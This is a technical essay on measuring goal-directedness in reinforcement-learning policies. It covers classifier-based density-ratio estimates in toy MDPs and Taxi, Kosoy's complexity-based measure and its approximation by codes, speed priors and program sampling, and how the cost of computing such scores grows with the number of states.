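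Lazzati and Metelli give a better reason to expect a uniform distribution here. They prove that if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly, all deterministic policies are equally likely to be optimal on average. For any two policies and any transition model, an equally likely model swaps the effects of the two policies' actions, so neither policy has an advantage overall. A score other than 1 must come from the structure of a particular environment.

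### From a classifier's odds to the score

Xu and Rivera avoid counting by training a classifier. Suppose we flip a fair coin, draw a policy from the goal-based scheme on heads and from the baseline scheme on tails, and then hide the coin. Let p be the probability that a given policy π came from heads. By Bayes' rule,

p = ½ · P(π | goal-based) / [½ · P(π | goal-based) + ½ · P(π | baseline)]

The halves cancel, and rearranging gives

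p / (1 − p) = P(π | goal-based) / P(π | baseline)

The right-hand side is the score. A classifier trained on many labelled policies estimates p, and its odds estimate the score. It can also estimate the score of a policy outside the sample if it has learned which properties of a policy matter.

This method is common in machine learning, where it is called density-ratio estimation. It requires a correction if the two classes differ in size, as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) notes. For example, with 100 goal-based policies and 900 random ones, we must multiply the odds by 9. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) warns that the estimates can still be badly biased when the classes are unequal or hardly overlap. Xu and Rivera used classes of equal size.

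High accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good estimate. In the two-state world with state utilities, a perfect classifier gives p = 2/3 to the two policies that settle in one state and p = 0 to the other two. These odds are exactly right, but the classifier identifies the source correctly only 75% of the time, because half of the random policies are ones that a goal could have produced.

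The opposite problem arises when the two schemes produce very different policies. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that a classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate but estimate the ratio poorly. In their experiments, this happened once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats, and collecting more data was a very inefficient remedy. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions stays below that threshold, because the divergence from uniform policy sampling can't exceed 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 nats. With 500 states and 6 actions, the limit is 896 nats, and the divergence exceeds 21 nats if the goal-based policies all choose the same action in each of just twelve states.

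Rhodes and colleagues solve the problem by inserting intermediate distributions, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the estimates. Xu and Rivera propose the same for policies, with dense sampling as the intermediate step. The ratio of sparse sampling to random policies equals the ratio of sparse to dense sampling times the ratio of dense sampling to random policies. Xu and Rivera also suggest another intermediate scheme, which draws a random value for every state, then a utility function consistent with those values, and then an optimal policy.

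### Ten thousand small worlds

For the first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had at least one self-loop, an action that led back to the same state. They gave random utilities to a random number of transitions, solved half of the MDPs, and assigned random policies to the other half. Then they trained two kinds of classifier, a logistic regression and a neural network with three layers of 64 units, to tell the solved policies from the random ones without access to the utilities.

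They tried three sets of inputs:

- the policy itself, together with the transition table and the discount factor
- the number of steps the policy takes from each starting state before it enters a loop, and the length of that loop
- whether the policy stays put in a state, and how many other states it could reach directly from the states it visits

The last set of features comes from work on power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to keep options available. Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by the number of directly reachable states and the distance to a loop. Policies looked more goal-directed when they passed through well-connected states and less so when they had many self-loops. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did little better than the logistic regression.

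This makes sense because a random policy takes a self-loop in at least 2.5 of the 10 states on average, whereas an optimal policy does so only where staying put is better than anything it could reach by moving. Xu and Rivera conclude that their metric is connected to power-seeking. The one-way world above already implies something close to this for optimal policies with random utilities. The experiment doesn't test whether systems that people would call goal-directed also score high, because it contains no such systems.

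A classifier whose only input is a summary of each policy can estimate only the average score of all policies with the same summary. The classifier's form can limit its estimates further. In the two-state world, suppose the only input is the number of states in which the policy stays. The correct scores for counts of 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 2 and 0, but a logistic regression can only make the odds rise or fall steadily with the count. Since both classes average one stay per policy, the best fit ignores the count and gives every policy a score of 1.

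The same limitation probably explains why the raw policy was a poor input. The index of the chosen action means little without information about where that action leads, and a logistic regression can't combine the two. Xu and Rivera suggest graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections between states.

### Sparse and dense goals look alike

Xu and Rivera also tried to separate policies for sparse utilities from policies for dense ones, but none of their classifiers and features could do it. In an earlier account of the same experiments, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) report that the two schemes gave almost equal results in these MDPs. They still find the failure a little surprising, because the classifiers could tell either kind of policy from a random one, and the sparse-to-dense ratio is the quotient of the sparse-to-random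 and dense-to-random ratios.

But we should expect this failure if the two schemes are that similar. Suppose a policy is 3 times as likely under sparse sampling as under random choice, and 2.9 times as likely under dense sampling. The quotient is 1.03, so even a perfect classifier would put the probability of "sparse" at 0.51. The sparse utilities also weren't very sparse, because the number of transitions with a utility was drawn uniformly from 1 to the total, so on average half of them had one.

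### The Taxi experiment

The next test used Taxi, a standard reinforcement-learning environment from the Gym collection. A taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and delivers the passenger to another. The 500 states combine the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. The six actions are four moves, a pick-up and a drop-off.

Xu and Rivera considered this environment too complex for value iteration, so they used trained policies instead of optimal ones. They trained the policies with Q-learning, which uses trial and error to learn a table of values for each action in each state. They trained fifty tables on dense utilities, which assign a random number to every state, and fifty on sparse utilities, which assign a random number to only five states (1%) and almost nothing to the rest. Each table was trained for 10,000 episodes, and its policy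 took the highest-valued action in every state.

They trained 40 graph neural networks to tell the two groups apart. With enough training, the loss on held-out policies fell below 0.2, where guessing would give 0.69. So the networks could distinguish sparse from dense here, with much sparser goals than in the small MDPs. But a network needed only a held-out loss below 0.6 to join the final ensemble. The held-out set also can't have been large, since there were only a hundred policies in total, so some networks may have passed by luck. A logistic regression on the policy overfitted, which is unsurprising with at least 500 inputs and so few examples.

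### Tests on unfamiliar policies

A low loss shows that the classifiers separate the two training groups, but they may do so using something other than goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera therefore rated policies from other sources, using the sparse-versus-dense classifiers and another set trained to tell dense-utility policies from random ones.

The classifier rated policies trained on Taxi's ordinary rewards as strongly goal-based rather than random, as Xu and Rivera had hoped. These rewards are fairly sparse, with +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step, but the other classifiers rated them as dense. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can earn the +20 only once per episode, while a policy trained on random state utilities can return to a good state repeatedly. They call this explanation incomplete.

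The classifiers also rated policies refined by Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible continuations before each move. If explicit planning is a mark of goal pursuit, the refined policies should have scored at least as high as the original policies. Their ratings were in the same direction but less extreme, and classifiers with a higher held-out loss rated them as less goal-directed than the originals.

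In a third test, Xu and Rivera altered trained policies in about half of the states where the taxi stayed put, replacing the action with one that moved it. An agent with random state utilities should remain in a good state, so the change should have lowered the rating, but the altered policies scored higher than the originals. The ratings also depended on the sampling scheme, and all the test policies looked much sparser when utilities were given to 10% of states instead of 1%. Xu and Rivera describe these tests as inconclusive.

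### The failed coherence test

The clearest negative result came from John Wentworth's definition of coherence. If an agent cares only about the distant future, it gets no payoff along the way, so the value of its present state should equal the value of the best state it can move to. A policy is coherent if some assignment of values makes all its choices fit this rule. In the discussion of Xu, Ngo and Soto's post, Wentworth gives the example of a policy that moves from A to B when it could stay in A, and from B to A when it could stay in B. Its choices imply that each state is worth more than the other.

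The policy that always switches in the two-state world scores 0 with state utilities, in agreement with Wentworth, but 1.17 with transition utilities, because these can reward the move itself. Richard Ngo replied to Wentworth that some value function always fits a policy, which is true if payoffs are allowed at every step. He then sketched a direct check for a region without payoffs, which tests whether the policy takes the shortest path to each exit it uses and whether its choices between exits are consistent enough to rank them.

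For the Taxi test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in each trained policy, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no assignment of values could fit its choices. The ratings should have dropped, but they stayed about the same. They then swapped actions in pairs throughout the policy, so that north became south, east became west and pick-up became drop-off. The ratings still didn't change. A reversed policy might serve some other goal, such as reaching a corner, which could justify its rating, but this explanation is less plausible for a taxi stuck in loops.

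Xu and Rivera wondered whether Wentworth's definition was at fault. They measured how far a Q-table departs from his rule during ordinary training and found that the gap grew. The rewards explain this more simply. In a fully trained table, the gap for each action equals the size of its immediate reward. Two of the six actions, pick-up and drop-off, nearly always give a reward of −10, and the four moves give −1, so the average gap should end up near 4. If the table starts with all zeros, as is usual, the gap starts at 0 and has to rise. The growth is therefore not evidence against the definition, which was never meant for an agent that receives a reward at every step.

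### Traces of training

Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers learned to rely on how often the taxi stays where it is, which would explain all of these results. A random policy chooses pick-up or drop-off in a third of the states, almost always without effect, and it also drives into walls. A trained policy stays in place less often. A classifier that counts such states would rate a policy as more goal-based if its remaining stays were removed, and it would not detect a reversal of every move.

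In the comparison with random policies, the Taxi tables had trained for only ten episodes. At the environment's usual limit of 200 moves per episode, this allows at most 2,000 updates to a table with 3,000 entries. The classifiers rated these policies as strongly goal-based even though the policies had barely begun to learn the task. The classifiers therefore seem more likely to have detected a side effect of training than the pursuit of a goal.

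Training can leave other traces. In 100 of Taxi's 500 states, the passenger is already at the destination, and the taxi never makes a decision there during training. If the table starts at zero and the program breaks ties by taking the first action, every trained policy will choose the same action in all 100 states. A classifier could then use those states alone to tell trained policies from random ones perfectly.

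Xu and Rivera took precautions against this kind of shortcut. They noticed that training on sparse utilities produced tables with much smaller numbers, so they gave the classifiers only the resulting policies. They also refined half of the training policies with tree search, so that not all of them came from the same process. When they varied how long the Taxi tables had trained, the sparse-versus-dense rating stayed near zero for tables trained for more than about ten episodes. They take this as a sign that briefly trained policies are good enough for building a classifier. But the rating could equally have stayed constant because the classifier responds to something all trained policies share.

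A better precaution would be to compute the policies by value iteration instead of training them. Taxi has only 3,000 combinations of state and action. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Xu and Rivera used, a thousand rounds of value iteration take 3 million evaluations and shrink the initial error by a factor of more than 20,000. Ten thousand episodes of Q-learning can take 2 million updates and still never update some combinations. For about the same amount of work, Xu and Rivera could have had nearly exact optimal policies, with no traces of training for the classifier to learn from. If the coherence test still failed with these policies, the problem would be in the classifier or the score itself.

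Xu and Rivera presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and call it preliminary. They also point out that, outside toy examples, nobody has a set of policies with known goal-directedness to check a classifier against, a problem that better engineering won't solve.

### What the sampling costs

Most of the computation happens before anyone scores a system. The small-MDP experiment required solving about 5,000 planning problems, and the Taxi experiment required a million training episodes. The Taxi experiments took about three hours on a laptop. Once the classifier is trained, scoring a policy takes one pass through it, plus a count of the policy's loops and exits if those are the inputs.

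Unknown-utility MEG requires a new search for each system. If each search takes 1,000 runs of soft value iteration, solving 5,000 MDPs takes about as much computation as scoring five systems. The classifier therefore takes less computation for scoring hundreds of policies in one environment, such as successive versions of a policy during training, but more for scoring a single system.

The classifier for the small MDPs worked across thousands of environments because its inputs were general features such as self-loops. The Taxi classifiers were trained on only one environment, so a new environment would require new policies and new training. A search over goals requires neither, and when it returns a suspicious score, the researcher can inspect the utility function behind it.

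## How can a simplicity prior that cannot be computed be approximated?

A flexible search over goals can fit a system's behaviour too closely. For example, the mouse on the three-by-three grid scored higher for a goal that rewarded every square along its route than for one that rewarded only the cheese. A score can guard against such goals by penalizing each one for the length of its description. The most general penalty is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the goal, but no algorithm can calculate this exactly for every goal, so researchers use substitutes.

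### Programs as descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal machine, which is a machine that can run any program. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list will print them.

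The Solomonoff prior turns program lengths into probabilities. Suppose we feed the machine a program made of random coin flips. The prior probability of x is the chance that the output starts with x:

prior(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and the largest term comes from the shortest program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) note in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that this prior is equivalent to a weighted average of all computable hypotheses that gives simpler ones more weight.

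No program can compute K. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is above a million bits. Writing the number "a million" takes about 20 bits, so the whole program might have 1,100 bits. But by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string.

To find the shortest program for x, we would have to run every shorter program, and no general test can determine whether a program that is still running will ever finish. We can't compute the Solomonoff prior exactly either, because any program still running might print x and add to the sum. As we compute longer, our estimate of K falls and our estimate of the prior rises, but we never learn how far either is from its true value.

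### Kosoy's measure

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy defines the goal-directedness of a policy π as

g(π) = max over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. M is a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior represents the system's beliefs about the world, and K(u, M) is the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and the beliefs.

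A computable policy can't score much more than its own complexity. Kosoy therefore interprets the score g as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts optimally under the Solomonoff prior, has an infinite score because no program of any length does as well. Kosoy conjectures that most random policies score low despite their high complexity. If a policy runs on a machine with finitely many internal states, its score can't exceed roughly the length of the machine's transition table, and nobody knows whether any such policy comes close to that limit.

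An earlier version of Kosoy's measure penalized beliefs according to their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Solomonoff prior, rather than the length of a machine's description. Another version also penalized computation, by adding up the program's length, the logarithm of its running time, its memory use, and the time and memory used to prepare it, each multiplied by an adjustable weight.

A third version uses a probability instead of the shortest policy. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a simplicity prior does at least as well as π. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the score is 10 bits. Kosoy slightly prefers the version with the shortest policy, because she knows that computable policies can score arbitrarily high on it. But the probability version is easier to estimate, since a researcher can draw policies from the prior and count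 how many do at least as well as π.

### Why more computation doesn't bound the score

The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x). Establishing a lower bound requires proving that every shorter program fails to print x, including those that never halt. Kosoy's measure subtracts one complexity from another, so if both are replaced by upper bounds, the result may be higher or lower than the true difference.

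Suppose the shortest adequate policy found so far takes 80 bits and the shortest description of the goal found so far takes 50, so the estimated gap is 30 bits. If a longer search then finds a 40-bit policy, the estimate drops to −10. If it then finds a 20-bit description of the goal, the estimate rises to 20. However long the search runs, the true value could be higher or lower than the current estimate.

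The maximum over goals doesn't help with the approximation either. Any candidate goal gives a lower bound on MEG, but here even a single candidate's value is unknown. Xu and Rivera also point out that the definition requires a search over all utility functions and all universal machines.

If we know an MDP's transition probabilities, we can calculate the expected utility of any policy exactly, so we can check which policies do at least as well as the observed one. But the description lengths are still uncomputable.

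### A code for 40 cells

The simplest substitute is to choose a code and use its lengths as the complexities. For example, on a grid with four rows, ten columns and no wind, each utility value takes 3 bits if there are eight possible levels.

| What the code describes | Calculation | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded cell | log₂ 40 + 3 | 8.3 |
| A utility for every cell | 40 × 3 | 120 |
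| One of four actions for every cell | 40 × 2 | 80 |

(These figures leave out the bit or two that a decoder would need to tell the formats apart.)

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a row, has nine moves, and gets utility only for ending at the right end. Writing its policy as a table takes 80 bits and writing its goal takes 8.3, so the difference seems to be about 72 bits. If we read this as a likelihood ratio, it favours the goal by more than 10²¹ to one.

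But the minimum in Kosoy's definition ranges over every policy that does equally well, including "always go right". Naming one of four actions takes 2 bits, so the gap for this goal is 2 − 8.3, or −6.3 bits. The gap is negative because the goal takes more bits to state than a rule that achieves it. The overall score is about zero, because the maximum over goals includes indifference between all cells, which takes almost no bits to describe.

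Even without such short rules, 80 bits would be too many. The agent makes its decisions in only nine cells, so any table that assigns "right" to those nine does equally well, whatever it assigns to the other 31. A random table does this with probability 4⁻⁹, or 2⁻¹⁸, so the probability version of the measure gives 18 bits for the policy and a gap of 9.7 bits. Most of the original 72 bits specified actions in cells the agent never visits.

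An optimal policy for a large maze may not follow a simple rule, but a planner can still shorten its description. A program that contains value iteration, the goal and the transition probabilities can compute an optimal policy. The goal and the transition probabilities also appear in the term we subtract, so they cancel, and the gap can't be much larger than the length of value iteration. If value iteration takes 1,000 bits, the gap is at most about 1,000 bits, even in a maze with a million cells, where the policy table takes 2 million bits.

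A similar argument first led Kosoy to think that the measure had to penalise computation. She later realised that the version without this penalty can still work, because no program can plan exactly under the Solomonoff prior. In a finite MDP with known transitions, however, exact planning is possible and the limit applies. A penalty of one bit for each doubling of the running time raises the limit only slightly. Eight billion evaluations, for example, add 33 bits. A score meant to give much credit for difficult planning needs a larger penalty on running time.

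### Lists, sparse goals and utility families

Most methods that researchers have run restrict the set of goals directly. Any prior over goals is equivalent to a code, because a probability of 2⁻ᵏ corresponds to a description of k bits. Each of the four balloon goals of Orseau and colleagues therefore has a description length of 2 bits, and every other goal has an infinite description length. Xu and Rivera treat sparse utility functions as simple, and MacDermott and colleagues apply no complexity penalty to any member of their utility family.

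The lengths below show how much these choices matter for three utility functions on the 40-cell grid.

| Code | One rewarded cell | Utility equal to the row number | 40 arbitrary values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each one-cell goal | 5.3 | Excluded | Excluded |
| List of rewarded cells and their values | 8.3 | 120 | 120 |
| Linear function of row and column, 3 bits per coefficient | Excluded | 6 | Excluded |
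| Full table | 120 | 120 | 120 |

"The higher the row, the better" is a simple goal, but it gives nonzero utility to 30 of the 40 cells (if the rows are numbered from 0 to 3). A code based on sparsity therefore uses as many bits for it as for 40 arbitrary numbers. The linear family can describe it in 6 bits but can't describe a goal that rewards only one cell.

Uniform sparsity sampling strongly favours sparse goals. Suppose we draw the number of rewarded cells uniformly from 1 to 40 and then choose that many of the 40 cells at random. Each one-cell pattern has a probability of 1 in 1,600, while each 20-cell pattern has a probability of about 1 in 5.5 trillion, because there are far more 20-cell patterns. The difference is about 32 bits.

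### Weighing the length of a goal against the evidence

A score can also subtract the length of a goal's description from the evidence for that goal. The score subtracts this length only once, whereas the evidence accumulates with every episode. On the mouse's nine squares, describing a goal that rewards one square takes log₂ 9 + 3 = 6.2 bits, or 4.3 nats. The more detailed goal rewards the cheese square and the three squares on the way to it. There are 126 ways to choose four squares out of nine, so describing this goal takes log₂ 126 + 12 = 19.0 bits, or 13.2 nats.

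If the mouse takes the same route every time, each run adds 3.75 nats of evidence for the cheese goal and 5.55 for the detailed one. Subtracting the length of each goal gives these totals in nats.

| Number of runs | Cheese only | Cheese and route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −7.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | −2.1 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 42.3 |

After one run, neither goal does better than random choice. The cheese goal is ahead from the second run to the fourth, and the detailed goal overtakes it on the fifth. This seems reasonable, because a mouse that didn't care which of the six shortest routes it took would have only a 1 in 1,296 chance of repeating its first route four times in a row. The timing depends on the code. With 2 bits per value, the detailed goal overtakes on the fourth run.

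Penalizing long descriptions doesn't help to choose between two goals whose descriptions are equally short. Suppose a mouse runs for the cheese but always gets caught in a trap one square before it. "Wants to reach the trap" takes as many bits as "wants to reach the cheese", and it fits the mouse's path better. To find out which goal the mouse has, someone would have to move the trap and see where the mouse goes.

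### Speed priors

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Filan and colleagues define one in which a program p that runs for t steps has the weight

2^(−ℓ(p)) / t

A program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore has the same weight as an instantaneous program that is 10 bits longer. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan and colleagues show that its weights are 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t up to a constant factor, so it penalises length twice as heavily.

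Dividing each program's weight by its running time makes the prior computable. Under the Solomonoff prior, the weights of all the programs that print x add up to at most 1. Programs that run for more than T steps have their weights divided by more than T, so together they contribute less than 1/T. We can therefore stop every program after T steps with an error of less than 1/T.

A program can read up to T bits in T steps, so the calculation may have to try about 2^T programs. The prior probability of a string of n bits can be as small as roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a useful estimate needs T to be at least about 2ⁿ, which makes the running time doubly exponential in n. For a string of only 10 bits, 2^T is already 2¹⁰²⁴. Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, because its heavier penalty on length makes long programs negligible, but for an 80-bit policy table even 2⁸⁰ steps would be about 10²⁴. Filan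 and colleagues prove that neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general.

Speed priors lose little predictive accuracy on sequences that a fast program can generate. If such a sequence is deterministic, Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor using either Schmidhuber's speed prior or their own makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence. For random sequences, they prove a similar bound for their own prior but leave the question open for Schmidhuber's.

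Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for devices. Under the Solomonoff prior, the devices include an interpreter that takes a goal and works out how to pursue it, so describing an agent as a device takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits. A speed prior allows a larger difference between the agent and device descriptions because it also penalizes the time the interpreter spends planning.

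However, Orseau and colleagues' agent model doesn't penalize planning. If devices are penalized for computation and agents aren't, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving a goal the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)). In the 40-cell code, this raises the penalty for one rewarded cell from 8.3 to 16.6 bits and for a full table from 120 to 240 bits.

Doubling the length is a crude correction, because planning takes equally long for both goals. With nine moves, value iteration makes 40 × 4 × 9 = 1,440 evaluations. At one bit for each doubling of the number of evaluations, that adds 10.5 bits to either goal, for totals of 18.8 and 130.5. Doubling the length gives about the right total for the simple goal but far too high a total for the complex one. In a finite MDP, it would be easy to count the planning steps and add bits for them directly.

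### Sampling short programs

Another option is to draw programs at random. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) does this for a different score, universal intelligence, which is an agent's expected reward in every computable environment, weighted by 2^(−K) so that simpler environments count for more. Legg and Veness replaced these weights with a form of the Solomonoff prior. They generated programs from random bits, which made each program's chance of appearing match its weight, so they could average the agent's rewards over the sample without further weighting.

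They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. They gave each program 1,000 steps per interaction with the agent and discarded the roughly 10% that exceeded this limit. They also removed pointless code, such as an instruction followed by its opposite, and discarded programs that never read input or never wrote output. They used one random bit to choose whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards, so agents acting at random had an expected score of zero.

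Sampling was slow because halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples. Legg and Veness ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of the rewards reversed, so some of the chance variation cancelled out. They also grouped the programs by length and by the symbol patterns they contained, then sampled more from the groups whose results varied most. This grouping made the estimates roughly four times as efficient.

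The same method could draw utility functions for a gridworld, with each short program assigning a number to every cell. But it suits Kosoy's measure less well than the average of bounded rewards that Legg and Veness estimate. Rare programs contribute little to that average, but Kosoy's measure takes a maximum, which a single rare goal can determine. In the 40-cell code, a particular 8.3-bit goal appears about once in 320 draws, a 30-bit goal about once in a billion, and a 120-bit table practically never. Sampling is better suited to the agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues because that mixture is an average over goals.

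Sampling could also estimate the probability version of Kosoy's measure for a chosen goal. In the example of the agent that crosses a row, about one random table in 262,144 does as well as the agent, which corresponds to 18 bits. A few million draws would give a reasonable estimate of that figure. If we draw short programs instead of tables, "always go right" comes up far more often, so the estimate falls. This method also misses any policy that requires a long calculation, because of the step limit.

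### The choice of language

Kosoy notes that switching to another universal machine changes g by at most a constant. This constant depends on the length of an interpreter for one machine written on the other, which could be hundreds or thousands of bits. A difference of that size is negligible for a policy with a complexity of a billion bits. But every object in the 40-cell grid takes at most 120 bits, so in a world this small the choice of language can determine the whole result.

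According to Legg and Veness, the choice of language affects which environments get more weight in their test. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A more complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would bring the test closer to real life but be much harder to develop. They expected the choice to matter for ordinary learning algorithms, but they tried only BF, so their results don't show how much.

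The inferred goal may also change with the language. Kosoy suggests taking the utility function that achieves or nearly achieves the maximum as the system's goal. She expects this goal to be reasonably stable only for highly goal-directed policies, and notes that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. She also conjectured that if AIXI's policy is optimal for two utility functions, the two functions must be equivalent in a certain local sense. This turned out to be false as stated, though a modified version may hold.

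A practical safeguard is to repeat the calculation with several reasonable codes, such as a list of cells, a linear function and a short program. If a system scores well above zero with all of them, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one code. If the sign of the score changes between codes, as it could for the agent that always goes right, the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion.

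A proposal from 2025 would measure competence without first choosing a prior over goals. It would test how well a system achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as obtaining energy, and then look for differences between equally competent systems. In simple cases, this can show how many independent numbers are needed to specify a goal. Suppose an agent chooses once between going left and going right, and then stays there forever. Its values for the two destinations can be anything, but the value of the starting state must equal the larger of the two. At 3 bits per value, describing its preferences takes 6 bits instead of 9. The independent values are harder to identify when states form loops, and the proposal doesn't include a general algorithm. It would also underrate systems with certain goals. A system whose goal is to shut down as soon as possible has no use for energy,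 so it would seem incompetent even if it pursued that goal perfectly.

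## How does the cost grow with the number of states?

A laptop can plan on CliffWorld's 40 squares almost instantly. Planning on a grid with a million squares would still be feasible, because the work per decision grows only in proportion to the number of states. But the number of states doubles with every on-off feature added, so a world with a short description can have more states than any computer can store.

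### Counting the operations

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the horizon, and suppose that each action can lead to k different states. At each decision, for every state and action, soft value iteration multiplies the probability of each possible next state by the value that follows from it. One backward pass therefore takes

H × S × A × k multiplications

In CliffWorld, k is 2 because the wind either blows or doesn't. With 28 decisions, the fewest that allow the highest reported score, a backward pass takes 28 × 40 × 4 × 2 = 8,960 multiplications, plus 4,480 exponentials and 1,120 logarithms. The forward pass takes about the same amount of computation. For a search with 1,000 gradient steps and ten random starts, planning takes about 180 million multiplications, or about a fifth of a second at a billion per second.

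The neural network takes more computation than the planning here. With two input coordinates and 256 hidden units, it needs about 768 multiplications to compute the utility of one square, and roughly twice that many more for the gradient. That comes to 92,000 multiplications per step for the whole grid, compared with 18,000 for planning. Both figures grow in proportion to S, but only the planning figure grows with the horizon.

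If the goal is known, ten to twenty halvings are usually enough to fit β. The program can also skip the forward pass and compute the model's expected utility during the backward pass.

Larger grids need longer horizons. Crossing from corner to corner takes 198 moves on a 100 × 100 grid and 1,998 on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid. A pass therefore takes about 16 million multiplications on the smaller grid and 16 billion on the larger, a 1,000-fold increase for 100 times as many squares. At a billion multiplications per second, 1,000 gradient steps on the larger grid take about nine hours for each random start, and a larger grid may well need more steps. MacDermott and colleagues warn that computing MEG may be intractable in high-dimensional settings, and they call their experiments preliminary.

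### Storing the transitions

The simplest way to store the transition probabilities is a dense table, with one entry for every combination of state, action and next state. In a gridworld, nearly all entries are zero because a move can reach only one or two squares. A sparse table lists only the possible transitions. If each transition takes 8 bytes for the probability and 4 for the number of the next state, the sparse table for a world with four actions and two successors per action takes 96 bytes per state.

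| States | Dense table | Sparse table |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51 KB | 3.8 KB |
| 10,000 | 3.2 GB | 0.96 MB |
| 1,000,000 | 32 TB | 96 MB |

Sparse storage also saves time. A pass over the dense table does a multiplication for each of the S possible next states instead of only k, so it takes 20 times as long with 40 squares and 500,000 times as long with a million.

With a sparse table, the values can take up more memory than the transitions. The backward pass computes the policies from the last decision to the first, but the forward pass uses them in the opposite order. The simplest program therefore stores the value of every state at every decision, which takes 16 GB on the million-square grid. Storing only the values for every 45th decision and recomputing the others as needed reduces this to about 0.7 GB, but adds one more backward pass.

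### Twenty switches

Suppose we add 20 on-off switches to CliffWorld, each of which flips when the agent steps on it. A state now consists of the agent's square and the setting of every switch, so there are 40 × 2²⁰ states, or about 42 million. The sparse table grows to 4 GB and the dense one to 56 petabytes. A pass with 28 decisions requires 9.4 billion multiplications but still takes only about ten seconds. With 40 switches there are 44 trillion states, and even the sparse table takes 4 petabytes.

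The cost is therefore polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of state variables. A programmer can describe the 40 switches in a few lines, but this short description doesn't help a planner that lists every state. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, when descriptions are very succinct, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy for every system in time polynomial in the length of its description.

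Particular worlds are often easier to solve than the worst case. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, give the example of an investor who knows today's price, which limits the prices that are likely in the near future. Similarly, an agent with a fixed starting square and five decisions can produce at most 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of moves and gusts, so a planner that considers only reachable states can skip most of the 42 million states. This saving shrinks as the horizon grows.

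Independence between the variables can also reduce the computation. Suppose all 20 switches flip at random, independently of one another. Any of the 1,048,576 settings can then follow any other, so a sparse table saves nothing. But we can average over one switch at a time, using two multiplications per switch, so each setting needs 40 multiplications instead of about a million.

*Probabilistic Hazard Analysis Framework with Stochastic Optimal Control for Deteriorating Civil Infrastructure* (2026) compares a standard sparse-matrix solver with a structured method that never builds the full matrices. Both were used to plan maintenance for a system with many deteriorating parts. The standard solver took 14 hours and about 500 GB of memory, while the structured method found the same policy in 45 minutes. When the model allowed earthquake damage to be correlated between parts, each state had many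 more successors. The standard solver then ran out of memory with 700 GB available, while the structured method needed 8 GB.

Researchers can also use more hardware. *madupite* (2025) describes a solver that spreads an MDP over a computing cluster and aims to solve MDPs with more than a million states exactly. It handles ordinary discounted planning, so it would suit the planning step of the agent–device comparison or the sampling ratio better than the planning step of MEG. For IRL, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports an application with hundreds of millions of states, and identifies the MDP solver as the main reason earlier work had stayed small. Part of its solution was to let users trade some accuracy for faster planning.

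### Listing goals or fitting them

The number of possible goals grows much faster than the number of states. For yes-or-no goals, which mark each square as wanted or unwanted, each extra square doubles the number of goals, so forty squares allow 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion multiplications per second, running one backward pass for each goal would take 114 days, and fitting β with ten passes per goal would take about three years. Half of this work is redundant, because swapping wanted and unwanted squares doesn't change MEG.

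Gradient ascent avoids checking the goals one by one. One forward pass gives the difference in visits for all 40 squares, which is enough to adjust all 40 utilities. If the utilities are in a table, the search has a single peak and needs no restarts, so 1,000 steps take about 18 million multiplications. The resulting score is also an upper limit for every yes-or-no goal, since the family of all utility functions contains them. If the search has converged and the score is low, we can therefore rule out all 1.1 trillion yes-or-no goals.

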